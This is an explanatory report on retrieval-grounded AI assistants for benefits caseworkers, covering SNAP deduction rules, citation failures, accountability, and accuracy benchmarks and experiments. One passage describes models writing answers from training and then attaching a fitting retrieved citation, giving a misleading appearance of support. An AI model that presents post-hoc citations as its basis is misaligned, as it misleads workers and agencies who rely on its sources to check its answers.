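# Document-grounded AI assistants for frontline public-service staff, and who is accountable for what they say

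## How a grounded assistant answers an official's question, and what accountability means

A grounded assistant is a tool that answers questions from a chosen set of documents and shows which of them it used. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text in reply to a prompt. Public services and charities have begun to give these tools to frontline workers, the people who deal directly with the public. The main cases so far come from Citizens Advice in England and Wales, public-service counters in France, India's system for citizens' grievances, and non-profits in Los Angeles that help households claim benefits.

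In most of these settings, the tool drafts an answer, and a worker reads it, keeps or changes it, and stays responsible for what the client hears. This arrangement is usually called decision support. It protects the client only if the worker has the time and knowledge to notice and correct a wrong draft. How often workers do this is an empirical question. Whether they can do it depends partly on how the tool produces an answer, because opening the cited source reveals only some errors.

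### The job at the desk

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, describe how caseworkers at non-profits in Los Angeles help clients judge whether an application makes sense and then often help submit it. Each caseworker covers a dozen or more programmes, so she can hardly become an expert in each. Eligibility workers at the government agency, who accept or refuse the applications, have more training and cover far fewer programmes. One of the programmes is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food benefit, which California calls CalFresh.

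The rules are long and full of exceptions. Los Angeles County DPSS's *63-502 Income Definition, Exclusions and Deductions* (2026), a chapter of the handbook for eligibility staff at the county's Department of Public Social Services, covers only income and deductions for CalFresh. The January 2026 revision added guidance on crowdfunding accounts, virtual currency, TikTok earnings and many other topics. Older entries are complicated too. AmeriCorps, the national service scheme, has three branches. Payments from two of them do not count as income, but payments from the third, VISTA, count as earnings unless the volunteer was already receiving public assistance or CalFresh on joining.

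The rules also change. The federal law H.R. 1 raised the number of adults in California who can be subject to a SNAP work requirement from about 345,400 to about 954,800, according to state estimates reported by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). A caseworker has to keep up with such changes while a client sits across the desk, and the next client may ask about a different programme. A tool that looks up the rules would understandably appeal.

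### From question to cited draft

Nearly all grounded assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of documents for relevant passages and then has the model write an answer from them. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a paper on making the evidence behind AI output visible, credits Lewis and colleagues (2020) with the idea of combining what a model learned in training with an outside store of text. RAG appeals to agencies because they can replace a document in the store when a rule changes, without retraining the model.

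Before anyone asks a question, the agency or its supplier chooses the documents, and software splits them into passages, typically of a few hundred words. Short passages are easier to match against a question, and easier for a reader to check, than a whole manual. A second, smaller model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It has been trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The software stores the vectors in an index.

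When the caseworker types a question, the same small model converts it into a vector too. The software compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector p, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The search can therefore match a question about "bus fare to the clinic" to a passage about "transportation to obtain medical treatment", even though the two share hardly any words. It returns the highest-scoring passages, perhaps twenty. Many systems then rank these again, using a slower, more thorough model or rules that favour current guidance over old announcements, and keep a handful.

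The software then puts the remaining passages into a prompt with the question and instructions to answer only from these passages and to mark each statement with the number of the passage it relies on. The language model writes the draft, including the marks, and the software turns the marks into links. In this common design, the model generates the citations in the same way as the rest of the text. It has usually learned to place them sensibly, but no step so far compares each sentence with the passage it cites. Some systems add this comparison afterwards.

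A search for the passages nearest to a question always returns something, even when nothing in the documents is relevant, so the assistant needs a separate way to decline to answer. Designers can set a minimum similarity score, or instruct the model to reply that the documents hold no answer. Neither method is fully reliable, because a passage can closely match the topic of a question without answering it.

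### May a client deduct the cost of travel to the doctor?

The running example here comes from a bank of 770 test questions that Gosciak and colleagues wrote about SNAP. A client claims a deduction for the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Is the deduction valid? The benefit depends on household income after deductions, so a valid deduction can raise the monthly payment.

The federal rule is in section 273.9 of the SNAP regulations, available in the eCFR, the government's up-to-date online edition of federal regulations. A household can deduct medical expenses above $35 a month if the member who incurs them is elderly or disabled. The ninth item on the list of allowable costs is "Reasonable cost of transportation and lodging to obtain medical treatment or services". So the answer is yes only if the client is elderly or disabled.

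That short answer leaves out several conditions. For this deduction, "elderly" means 60 or over and "disabled" means receiving one of a set of disability benefits, according to the CalFresh Guide, an online reference to California's rules. A client with a bad back but no such benefit does not count as disabled. The age that matters is that of the person who travels, who may not be the person at the desk. A woman of 40 may have a good claim for her mother's trips but none for her own, if they form one household. The household must also pay the cost itself. Some private Medicare plans pay for transport, and a household cannot deduct what the plan reimburses, as Meyer explains in a summary of state guidance for Legal Services of Northern California (LSNC), a legal-aid organisation.

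California gives a flat deduction of $150 a month once verified medical costs pass $35, and a household with costs above $185 may instead deduct its actual costs minus the first $35, under the state letter of January 2026 that LSNC's *Extension of CalFresh Standard Medical Expense Deduction* summarises. For travel by private car, county staff must multiply the mileage by the IRS standard business rate, as LSNC reports from a state letter of February 2021. The IRS (2026) raised that rate to 76 cents a mile from 1 July 2026.

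For example, a 67-year-old client drives 60 miles a month to a clinic and has no other medical costs. At 76 cents a mile, her travel comes to $45.60. That is over $35, so her household gets the $150 deduction. A 45-year-old neighbour who receives no disability benefit and drives the same distance to the same clinic can deduct nothing.

### Five ways to get it wrong

The first possible failure is that the search misses the right passage. In the federal text, the condition about age and disability is in the paragraph's opening sentence, and travel is the ninth item below it. Software that splits the text every few hundred words can put the two in different passages. A question about medical travel then retrieves only the ninth item, which on its own seems to apply to everyone, so the assistant drafts a yes for the 45-year-old neighbour. A caseworker who opens the link will see a real line of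 federal regulation that matches the draft, and will find the mistake only if she scrolls up to the start of the paragraph.

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes how the team behind the British government's chatbot addresses this problem by splitting pages into coherent sections and keeping the headings attached. That would help only partly here, because the heading is "Excess medical deduction" and contains nothing about who qualifies.

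A passage can also be relevant but out of date. The page on medical expenses in the CalFresh Guide still gives the mileage rate as "currently 58 cents", a figure from 2019. At that rate, the 67-year-old client's 60 miles come to $34.80, twenty cents short of the threshold, so an assistant working from that page would tell her caseworker that she gets no deduction. A filter that favours recently updated pages would let this one through, because it also cites the state letter of January 2026 on the $150 deduction. The mileage rate is hard to keep current because it can change within a year. The IRS (2025) set the business rate for 2026 at 72.5 cents, then raised it mid-year because fuel prices had risen, as the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS raises standard mileage rates for remainder of 2026* (2026) reported. Opening the citation might even make the caseworker more confident in the error, because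 the source matches the wrong draft. She can catch it only if she already knows the new rate from somewhere else.

The search may also return a correct, current passage that the model then misstates. The staff handbook in Alameda County, California, gives two figures for the standard deduction in separate paragraphs, $120 until the end of September 2024 and $150 from October 2024. A model that omits the dates may give the client the smaller deduction. Anyone who reads both paragraphs will see the error. A mistake in the mileage rate is harder to catch. The tax authority's announcement lists 76 cents a mile for business travel and, directly below, 23.5 cents for medical travel. A trip to the clinic is medical travel in the ordinary sense, so 23.5 cents looks right, but it reduces the amount for the client's 60 miles to $14.10. A caseworker who checks the announcement will find 23.5 cents listed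 for medical travel and feel reassured. She also needs the state letter, which says that the business rate applies.

Sometimes the question omits a fact that the answer depends on. Suppose the caseworker types "Can my client deduct travel to a doctor's appointment?" and gives no age or benefit history. Even if the document store is complete and current, and the search and citations are faultless, no document can supply the missing fact. A good assistant would answer conditionally or ask for the client's age, rather than assume the more common case and write a plain yes or no. Gosciak and colleagues mark 25 of their 770 questions as ones where the correct option changes with the client's attributes. In their test, a card lists the attributes beside the question, but in an office the worker has to get them from the client. To know what to ask, she must already suspect that age or a disability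 benefit makes a difference, which may be what she hoped the tool would tell her.

Finally, a citation may be real but fail to support the claim. The same section of the SNAP regulations also mentions travel in a provision that excludes from income the money an employer or training scheme reimburses for travel to the job, and in another that allows the cost of transport to a child-care facility. A draft could tell the neighbour of 45 that she may deduct her trips and cite the provision on job travel. The link would lead to federal law that mentions travel. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* lists citations of this kind among the faults that can persist even when retrieval has gone well. Researchers usually check for them with two measures, which *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) sets out: the share of claims that carry a citation, and how accurately the cited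 sources match the claims. A draft that cites a source for every claim can still score badly on the second measure.

A correct citation does not show that the model relied on the cited passage. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a model can write an answer from its training and then attach whichever retrieved passage fits. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that this creates a misleading appearance of credibility. It probably matters less to the caseworker, who can still verify the answer against a passage that supports it, than to the agency. If the model is answering from its training, replacing an old page with a new one may not change its answers, in which case the agency loses the main practical attraction of RAG.

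Gosciak and colleagues suggest word-for-word citations from policy documents as a remedy because they let a caseworker find and verify the answer herself, but add that this takes time and motivation that real offices may lack. The medical-travel example suggests that checking the source also misses some errors. It is a strong check against an irrelevant citation and a fair one against a garbled figure. It doesn't help when the page is out of date, and it helps with a missing condition or fact only if the reader looks beyond the cited lines.

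### Information, advice and decision

The same wrong sentence from the assistant does different damage depending on what the worker uses it for. The stakes are lowest when she gives information, such as explaining that SNAP has a medical deduction and that travel can count towards it. The client still has to work out whether the rule covers her. When the worker gives advice, she applies the rule to the client's case and tells the 67-year-old whether to claim. A decision comes from an official with legal power over the case, here the county's eligibility worker, who grants or refuses the deduction.

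A decision carries the most weight because it fixes what the household receives, and it leaves a file, a notice and a route of appeal. Advice is easy to underrate by comparison, but wrong advice not to claim usually escapes any later check. If a caseworker wrongly tells the neighbour of 45 to claim, the county will check the claim and turn it down, and some effort will be wasted. If the caseworker wrongly tells the client of 67 that 60 miles a month is not enough, the client never files the form. The county would have applied the correct rate, but no claim reaches it. No official refuses anything, so the client has nothing to appeal against, and she may never learn that she lost $150 a month in deductions.

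Information and advice are hard to separate in practice. A client who asks a general question mostly wants to know about her own case, and a worker who reads out a general answer lets her draw the conclusion. Some designers try to separate the two in software. GOV.UK Chat, for example, sorts requests for advice from questions that published guidance can answer. Gosciak and colleagues instead suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for questions that strongly affect a client's outcome, such as those about eligibility. But such questions are hard to recognize, since one about bus fares does not look important until someone works out that it decides the deduction.

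### What it means to be accountable

People often use "accountable" to mean little more than conscientious or open. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens gives the word a narrower sense that better suits the question of wrong answers. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

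The definition excludes some practices that might be mistaken for accountability. Showing one's sources is transparency, which may give a forum what it needs, but accountability also requires someone in particular to examine the sources and be able to act on what they find. Requiring a senior colleague to approve each draft before use is, on Bovens's terms, a form of control, because it steers conduct in advance rather than examining it afterwards. Still, people who expect to answer for their work later tend to take more care beforehand. The consequences in the definition need not be formal penalties. In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but still gets results, because a parliament can take up the findings and press the minister.

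The software cannot be the actor. A language model will produce an explanation when asked, but it has no obligation and faces no consequences. The research on citations suggests that its explanation may also have little to do with how it produced the answer. The account therefore has to come from people and organisations, and at least three of them contribute to every answer: the officer who used the draft, the agency that provided the tool, and the supplier that built it.

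Outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes four ways forums cope with it. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account. It can start with the person at the top, who takes the blame from outsiders and passes it down to subordinates. It can pick any member to answer for all, which he thinks is seldom fair. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, which he considers morally the most adequate approach. Courts and ombudsmen often find it easier to hold the organisation to account, because they don't first have to establish which official did what.

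A workable way to divide responsibility for a grounded assistant's wrong answer is by what each party contributed to it. The officer answers for what she could control, which includes establishing the client's age and benefits before asking, opening the source when the stakes called for it, and not passing on a draft that plainly contradicted its own citation. The agency chose the documents and has to keep them current, so it, or whoever maintains the store on its behalf, is responsible for the 58-cent page. The agency also decides how much time an officer has per client and what training she gets, and if it allows no time for checking, it cannot fairly blame her for not checking. The supplier is responsible for how the software splits the text, how well the search works, how often the model garbles a correct passage, and whether the tool requests missing facts or answers without them.

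These shares of responsibility overlap. An irrelevant citation is a fault in the product, but the officer could have caught it by reading the cited text. A missing condition may come from the way the supplier split the text or from the agency's choice of a badly laid-out document. The three also answer to different forums: the officer normally to her superiors, and the agency to courts, auditors and elected representatives, while the supplier is accountable mainly through its contract with the agency. The 67-year-old client is not a party to that contract, so if she wants an explanation for her lost deduction, she will have to start with the caseworker or the caseworker's organisation. Her legal rights then depend on the country and on who employed the caseworker.

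## How accurate grounded answers on public benefits are

How much checking a grounded assistant needs depends on how often its drafts are wrong. Two evaluations from 2026 give some idea of the error rate. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, scored general-purpose models on questions about SNAP. The models could search the web but had no curated set of official documents. The British government assessed its GOV.UK Chat, which has such a set but answers the public directly rather than through a caseworker.

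### The SNAP benchmark

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is a set of 459 questions like those SNAP clients ask, covering all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Vals AI developed it with the Center for Civic Futures and Code for America, two organisations that work on technology in American government. Each question comes with background facts about the client. For example, one client asks whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and mentions the size of the bonus only in conversation.

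Specialists in SNAP policy validated a list of criteria that a reliable answer to each question should meet. The lists average between six and seven criteria. A model's score is the share of all these criteria that its answers meet, so a score of 70% does not mean that 70% of its answers were right. The published scores come from a random sample of 230 questions.

Vals AI tested models under four conditions. In "neither", the model replied once to the question, relying on its training. In "web search", it could search the web before replying. In "multi-turn", it could not search but could talk with the client, played by another model, GPT-5.5, using the background facts. In "both", it could search the web and talk with the client, which comes closest to what a caseworker does.

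A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, graded the answers. When Vals AI checked it against human experts on 124 criteria, it agreed with them 80.6% of the time. It failed 15 criteria that the experts had passed and passed 7 that they had failed, so the published scores may be slightly low. The grader comes from Anthropic, whose models also lead the ranking. Vals AI also tried graders from three other companies, and they agreed with the experts almost as often.

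Of the twelve models that Vals AI compared under all four conditions, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 68.1% in the "both" condition, compared with an average of 58.4%. Later models appear only in the "both" condition. On the leaderboard of 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 was first of 50 models with 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90%. Opus 5 was still ahead in November, according to Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector*.

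Newer models are not always better at this task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64%, six points below Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scored ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency that upgrades the model behind its assistant therefore needs to test it again. The best scores also took a long time. Not counting the simulated client's turns, Opus 5 spent about 30 minutes on each question, which is too long for anyone to wait at a counter. Gemini 3.8 Flash took under three and a half minutes and scored 65.29%.

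### What conversation and documents add

The average scores under the four conditions were:

| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Letting models converse added 24.5 points, while web search added only 4.5, or 5.7 for models that could already converse. This fits the medical-travel example, where the answer depends on facts about the client.

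The size of the gain from conversation is uncertain, though. In the first version of Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which the company has since archived, conversation and search each added about seven points. Single replies scored much higher in that version (53.1% for Opus 4.8 in the "neither" condition, against 36.6% now), so conversation had less room to improve them. Scores in the "both" condition changed less, but Opus 4.8 still rose from 62.1% to 68.1% between versions, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

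The 4.5 points are also a poor guide to how much an agency's own documents would help, because a web search can only find what a state has published. In Vals AI's sample conversation, a client in Missouri asks how long leftover benefits stay on her card after her case closes. Federal rules let a state remove them either after 274 days without account activity or 274 days after each deposit. The model explained both options but could not find which one Missouri uses, and reported that the state's internal policy memos were password-protected. It advised her to plan for the stricter rule and spend each deposit within nine months.

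The experts' notes show that Missouri does count from the deposit. The model met three of the five criteria (60%), yet a client who followed its advice would have lost nothing. With the state's manual, it could presumably have given her the rule outright. Vals AI proposes future research on models given trusted official documents and recommends that agencies build narrow assistants on their internal manuals and notices. Code for America is working with Anthropic on such a tool for caseworkers, the SNAP Policy Navigator, which draws on federal, state and county policy. The benchmark scores provide little evidence of how well it will perform.

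### Which SNAP questions are hardest

Vals AI's policy specialists sorted the questions into seven phases of a case. The scores below are averages for the twelve models in the "both" condition.

| Phase | What the client needs | Average score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of benefits | Help with the payment card, balance or timing | 61.1% | 42 |
| Application and interview | Help to complete the application | 60.9% | 25 |
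| Recertification | Help to renew benefits | 60.6% | 39 |
| Pre-application | An idea of whether to apply | 59.7% | 34 |
| Denial or termination | Help to contest a refusal or a loss of benefits | 57.3% | 14 |
| Change reporting | Advice on a change in income or household | 56.0% | 70 |
| Overpayments and fraud | Help with a demand for repayment or an investigation | 41.5% | 6 |

The overpayments and fraud phase scored lowest by a wide margin, as it did in the archived version, but only six questions cover it. The other phases scored within about five points of one another. Change reporting had the lowest score among them, and that score is much more reliable because it is based on 70 questions.

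Accuracy varies more between topics than between phases. Answers about income averaged 54.8% and answers about household membership 55.1%, both on reasonably large samples. Answers about income deductions, the topic of the medical-travel example, averaged 59.1% on 13 questions. Answers for states where counties run SNAP, such as California, were about as accurate as those for other states.

The specialists noticed three patterns in the errors. Models did badly when the answer depended on the procedures of a state, county or local office. They also did badly on some recent changes, such as the new federal limits on immigrants' eligibility, but better on exceptions to the work requirement, perhaps because people had discussed these more widely online. And they struggled when several rules interacted, as in the 67-year-old's travel claim.

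### How GOV.UK Chat went from 76% to 90%

The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. Hundreds of invited users tried it later that year. Nearly 70% found its answers useful, but the Government Digital Service acknowledged in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that the answers were not as accurate as GOV.UK requires.

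The Government Digital Service then changed most parts of the system. It had specialists review every type of document on GOV.UK and set weights so that the search favours current and relevant guidance over pages that only resemble the question. The tool now gives a partial answer when GOV.UK covers only part of a question. After the model writes a draft, a second check can block it if it is unsuitable. The tool can also now ask a clarifying question when a user's wording is ambiguous, the ability that made the largest difference on the SNAP benchmark.

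According to the tool's official technical record, Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* of October 2025, the document store holds about 100,000 pages, which the software splits into roughly 700,000 passages. Whenever staff publish or edit a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the search index, so the tool doesn't answer from an old copy. This doesn't help when the page itself is out of date, like the one with the 58-cent mileage rate.

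Two public pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions through the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported that accuracy had risen from 76% on the team's earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, with an average wait of 10.7 seconds. The tool reached all users of the app in March 2026. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), Government Digital Service's announcement of the official launch in May, reported that the tool was performing as well as in the latest pilot.

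Subject specialists and automated tools judged the answers. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reported that, during an earlier pilot with small businesses, experts from HMRC, the tax authority, scored answers and the team compared them with model answers by content designers. The standard is fairly demanding, because an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that fail address only part of the question.

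The 90% figure comes from the Government Digital Service's assessment of its own product. Its report does not break the figure down by topic or indicate how serious the errors were. The agency credits the improvement to both its own data scientists and better underlying models, but does not separate their effects, so another agency that copied the design with a weaker model might not get the same result.

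### The test by tax specialists

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group put a series of common tax questions to the tool and reported in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) that its accuracy was below the government's figure of 90%. The group published no percentage and noted that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax, so the test can't refute the government's figure. But it described three answers in detail, and these are more informative than a percentage would be.

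One good answer concerned whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest has to file a tax return. The tool correctly answered that savings income requires a return only above £10,000, and added that other circumstances might also require one.

In another answer, the tool wrongly said that no capital gains tax is due when someone gives a house to their sister. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the rise in the house's value even though they received no money.

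The third answer could mislead. A pensioner with a pension of £33,000 asked whether he had to pay back his winter fuel payment, and the tool began with a plain no. He would have to repay it if his total taxable income exceeded £35,000, so another £3,000 from savings or rent would reverse the answer. The tool then suggested checking total income against the threshold, but the group worried that people would stop reading after the first line. A busy adviser with a client waiting could easily do the same.

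The government's testers and the tax specialists may also have meant different things by accuracy. The Government Digital Service checks facts against GOV.UK, while the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group compared answers with the tax rules. GOV.UK Chat does not draw on HMRC's detailed manuals, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), so an answer could match the general guidance and still omit an exception that a tax adviser would consider essential.

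### From percentages to errors per hundred questions

The two tests differ in almost every way, so their results don't show that grounding raises accuracy from 77% to 90%.

Vals AI scores each criterion separately, while the Government Digital Service scores whole answers. Suppose each question has seven criteria and a model meets 77% of all criteria. If its misses are random, about 16% of answers (0.77⁷) would meet all seven. If the misses are concentrated in as few answers as possible, 77% of answers would. The benchmark score alone can't show which is closer to the truth. By the same reasoning, GOV.UK Chat would probably score above 90% if graders gave it credit for the correct parts of incomplete answers.

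The questions also differ in difficulty. Vals AI selected common problems that clients have with their benefits, many of which depend on personal details. GOV.UK Chat users asked about topics from driving to the State Pension, and some of their questions need only a fact from one page.

The evaluations also treat refusals differently. A model that declines to answer a SNAP question meets few or none of the criteria, so refusing lowers its score. The Government Digital Service reports, separately from accuracy, that GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. A tool can raise its accuracy by declining hard questions, so GOV.UK Chat's accuracy figure means little without its answer rate, and vice versa.

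Other figures for grounded assistants have the same problem. The Los Angeles chatbot's 85% is its score on test questions, and the 80% for Caddy, the assistant at Citizens Advice, is the share of its drafts that supervisors approved.

Each figure can still give a rough idea of the workload for whoever has to check the answers.

| Measurement | Score | Out of a hundred questions |
|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat, earliest benchmark | 76% | 24 inaccurate answers, if it answers all of them |
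| GOV.UK Chat, 2026 | 90% | 10 inaccurate answers, if it answers all of them |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SNAP | 68.1% | About 200 of 640 criteria missed |
| Claude Opus 5, SNAP | 76.93% | About 150 of 640 criteria missed |

GOV.UK Chat does not answer every question. If the 90% applies only to the questions it answers, a hundred questions within its scope produce about 79 accurate answers, 9 inaccurate ones and 12 with no answer. A worker who asks a tool like this twenty questions a day would get an inaccurate answer about twice a day. Some of these answers would be incomplete but harmless. But counter staff probably get harder questions than app users do, because people with easy questions can often find the answers themselves, so the number of inaccurate answers at a counter may well be higher.

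### The errors that cost a client most

In all these scores, a trivial error counts the same as a ruinous one. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* gives an example of a minor mistake: an assistant that doesn't know SNAP excludes hot food might lead a shopper to take a rotisserie chicken to the till, where she would be embarrassed and have to put it back. The 67-year-old loses far more if a wrong answer stops her from claiming. Vals AI plans to classify its questions by what is at stake, but has not yet done so.

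Rare questions also have little effect on an average. Only 6 of the 230 scored questions concern overpayments and fraud, where a client may face a demand for money or an investigation. If the models had scored zero on all six, their average would have fallen by about one point, which a manager who looked only at the overall score would hardly notice.

An average also doesn't show whether errors are spread thinly or concentrated in a few very bad answers. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on questions they had generated from GOV.UK pages. The models had no access to documents, so the results don't directly measure the accuracy of grounded assistants, but they illustrate the problem. Each answer got a score from 0 to 1, which combined how many of its claims matched the expected answer with how much of that answer it covered. ChatGPT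 5.2's median score was 0.96, but its mean was only 0.81, because most answers were close to perfect and a minority were bad enough to pull the average far down. The models also almost never declined to answer. A worker who tried such a tool on a handful of questions would probably see only good answers and conclude that it was safe to rely on.

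## The Los Angeles caseworker chatbot: a randomized experiment and a field pilot

The scores for GOV.UK Chat and on Public Benefits Bench measure only the errors in a model's output. A caseworker may catch an error before the client hears it, or may reject a correct answer. Gosciak and colleagues measured both in a randomized experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles. The same five researchers and a sixth also evaluated a working chatbot that six organisations in Los Angeles County tried for 14 weeks.

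### A tool that copies its quotations

The chatbot comes from Nava, an American public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) that builds technology for government programmes. Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* describes the design, which followed more than 75 research sessions with caseworkers, subject experts and families. The document store holds only hand-picked official material, which caseworkers also train on. If it contains no answer, the model is instructed to reply that it doesn't know. Each reply has a plain-language summary, followed by quotations from the sources with links.

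Nava's model indicates which documents and paragraphs it used, and ordinary software then copies those paragraphs from the document store, so the model can't invent or garble a quotation. It can still pick a paragraph that is out of date or doesn't support its summary. But a caseworker can compare the summary with the source text on the same screen, which should make a misquoted figure easier to spot.

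The quotations made it harder to decide how to split the documents. Nava PBC found that one way of supplying the material gave more accurate answers and another gave more helpful quotations, so the team developed a third that combined the two. The medical-travel rule shows why accuracy and helpful quotations might conflict. The model needs both the paragraph's opening condition and the ninth item on the list, but a caseworker with a client waiting would rather read one line.

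Each answer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and a comment box below it. Someone who knows the new rule can report an outdated answer with a comment such as "policy is out-of-date", an example from Nava PBC's account, and the team can then fix the store for everyone.

Gosciak and colleagues tested this chatbot on the 89 questions from their experiment. It answered 85% correctly when the questions were multiple-choice. Its score fell to 76% when they removed the answer options, often because it focused on a minor point and never answered the question. Caseworkers type open questions, so 76% is the better estimate of the accuracy they would see. Even that may be too high, because the researchers' questions already contained the relevant facts.

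### Questions built from real mistakes

The test questions were based on mistakes in real SNAP cases. Gosciak and colleagues used data published by the US Department of Agriculture on cases that reviewers had checked for errors. From the 2017 to 2022 data, they selected common types of errors caused by agency staff, such as misapplying a policy or ignoring something the client had reported. GPT-4 then wrote five multiple-choice questions for each combination of topic and error type, following examples that the team had refined with quality-control auditors from two states.

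Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues report in *SNAP_scenarios*, the data set they released with the paper, that the auditors chose from more than 3,400 generated questions and edited those they kept. At least two auditors reviewed every answer. The team offers 500 questions to agencies and researchers on request and holds back the other 270. Testers can use the held-back questions if a future model has been trained on the released ones.

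These questions are deliberately hard and reflect errors that even the better-trained eligibility workers make. The caseworkers in the experiment said that, on average, about half of the questions resembled situations they meet day to day. Each question has four or five options, so guessing would score 20% to 25%.

### What 125 caseworkers did with the suggestions

The experiment ran from May to July 2025. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and each answered 45 questions online. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to a control group, which saw only the questions and a card with facts about the client. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question.

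The researchers generated the suggestions in advance rather than using a live chatbot. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with the instructions from Nava's chatbot. SNAP experts then helped choose the most helpful correct suggestion for each question and, for 35 of the questions, the most plausible incorrect one. By swapping correct suggestions for incorrect ones, the researchers set the accuracy of the simulated chatbot each person saw to one of ten levels, from 53% (21 of 45 suggestions incorrect) to 100%. The text appeared gradually, as if the chatbot were typing it.

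Because the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy themselves, the results don't go out of date when models improve. An agency can look up the results for the accuracy level that matches its own tool.

| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of suggestions | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low accuracy (53–73%) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium accuracy (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
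| High accuracy (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

The third column is calculated from the number of caseworkers at each level. Even poor suggestions raised scores by 8 percentage points, and the best raised them by 27. The levels below 96% had only five to eight caseworkers each, so the results for the three broad groups are more reliable than those for any single level.

These averages combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. To separate the two effects, Gosciak and colleagues took the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion and sorted them by how well the control group had done on them.

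| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

Correct suggestions helped most on hard questions, where they tripled the share of correct answers. Incorrect suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut the share of correct answers from three-quarters in the control group to three in ten.

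Gosciak and colleagues chose to study caseworkers partly because trained professionals can stop inaccurate answers from reaching clients, but in the experiment they seldom did. When caseworkers were shown a wrong suggestion, they answered fewer than one question in five correctly, about half the control group's rate and slightly worse than guessing.

The results were even worse on the four questions where the right answer depends on the client's circumstances, including the medical-travel question. Caseworkers got 33% of these right without a suggestion, 68% with a right one and 7% with a wrong one. The client card on their screen had the facts they needed to reject the wrong suggestion. With only four questions, the exact percentages mean little, but showing the card clearly did not protect caseworkers enough from wrong suggestions.

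The caseworkers also couldn't tell whether they had a good chatbot or a bad one. Afterwards they estimated what share of the suggestions had been correct, and the correlation between their estimates and the true share was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. How often they followed the suggestions depended mainly on the person and very little on how good the suggestions were. Caseworkers who had often agreed with the chatbot in earlier questions tended to keep agreeing with it. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

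### How accurate a tool must be before it helps

The figures for right and wrong suggestions make it possible to work out the accuracy at which a tool starts to do more good than harm. Let N be the caseworkers' accuracy with no suggestion, R their accuracy after a right suggestion and W their accuracy after a wrong one. If the tool is right on a share p of the questions, their expected accuracy is pR + (1 − p)W. The tool breaks even when this equals N, so

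p = (N − W) / (R − W)

For all 35 questions, the break-even figure is (38.0 − 18.5) / (72.9 − 18.5), or about 36%. The last column of the table gives the figure for each level of difficulty. The researchers don't report these figures, which are calculated from the published averages.

The calculation assumes that people react to a wrong suggestion the same way whether their tool is mostly right or mostly wrong. The data support this. Once the regressions control for whether the suggestion on a given question was right, the tool's overall accuracy makes almost no further difference.

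The 36% break-even point is a poor target for an agency because more than half of the 35 questions were hard. With an equal mix of easy, medium and hard questions, it would be 52%. A regression on the full set of 45 questions per person gives a similar figure, 48%, although that is slightly below the lowest accuracy tested. If four in five questions were easy and the fifth hard, which may be closer to some caseworkers' usual work, the tool would need to be right 69% of the time. Nava's chatbot, at 76% on open questions, would still help in all these cases, but not if every question were easy, which would raise the break-even point to 81%.

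The 81% figure rests on four questions, and the way the researchers defined "easy" probably inflates it. They used the control group's scores both to label the questions and as the baseline. If the group did well on a question partly by luck, the question counted as easy and the lucky score made the later fall look larger. The true break-even point for easy questions could be well below 81%, but is probably still far above the one for hard questions.

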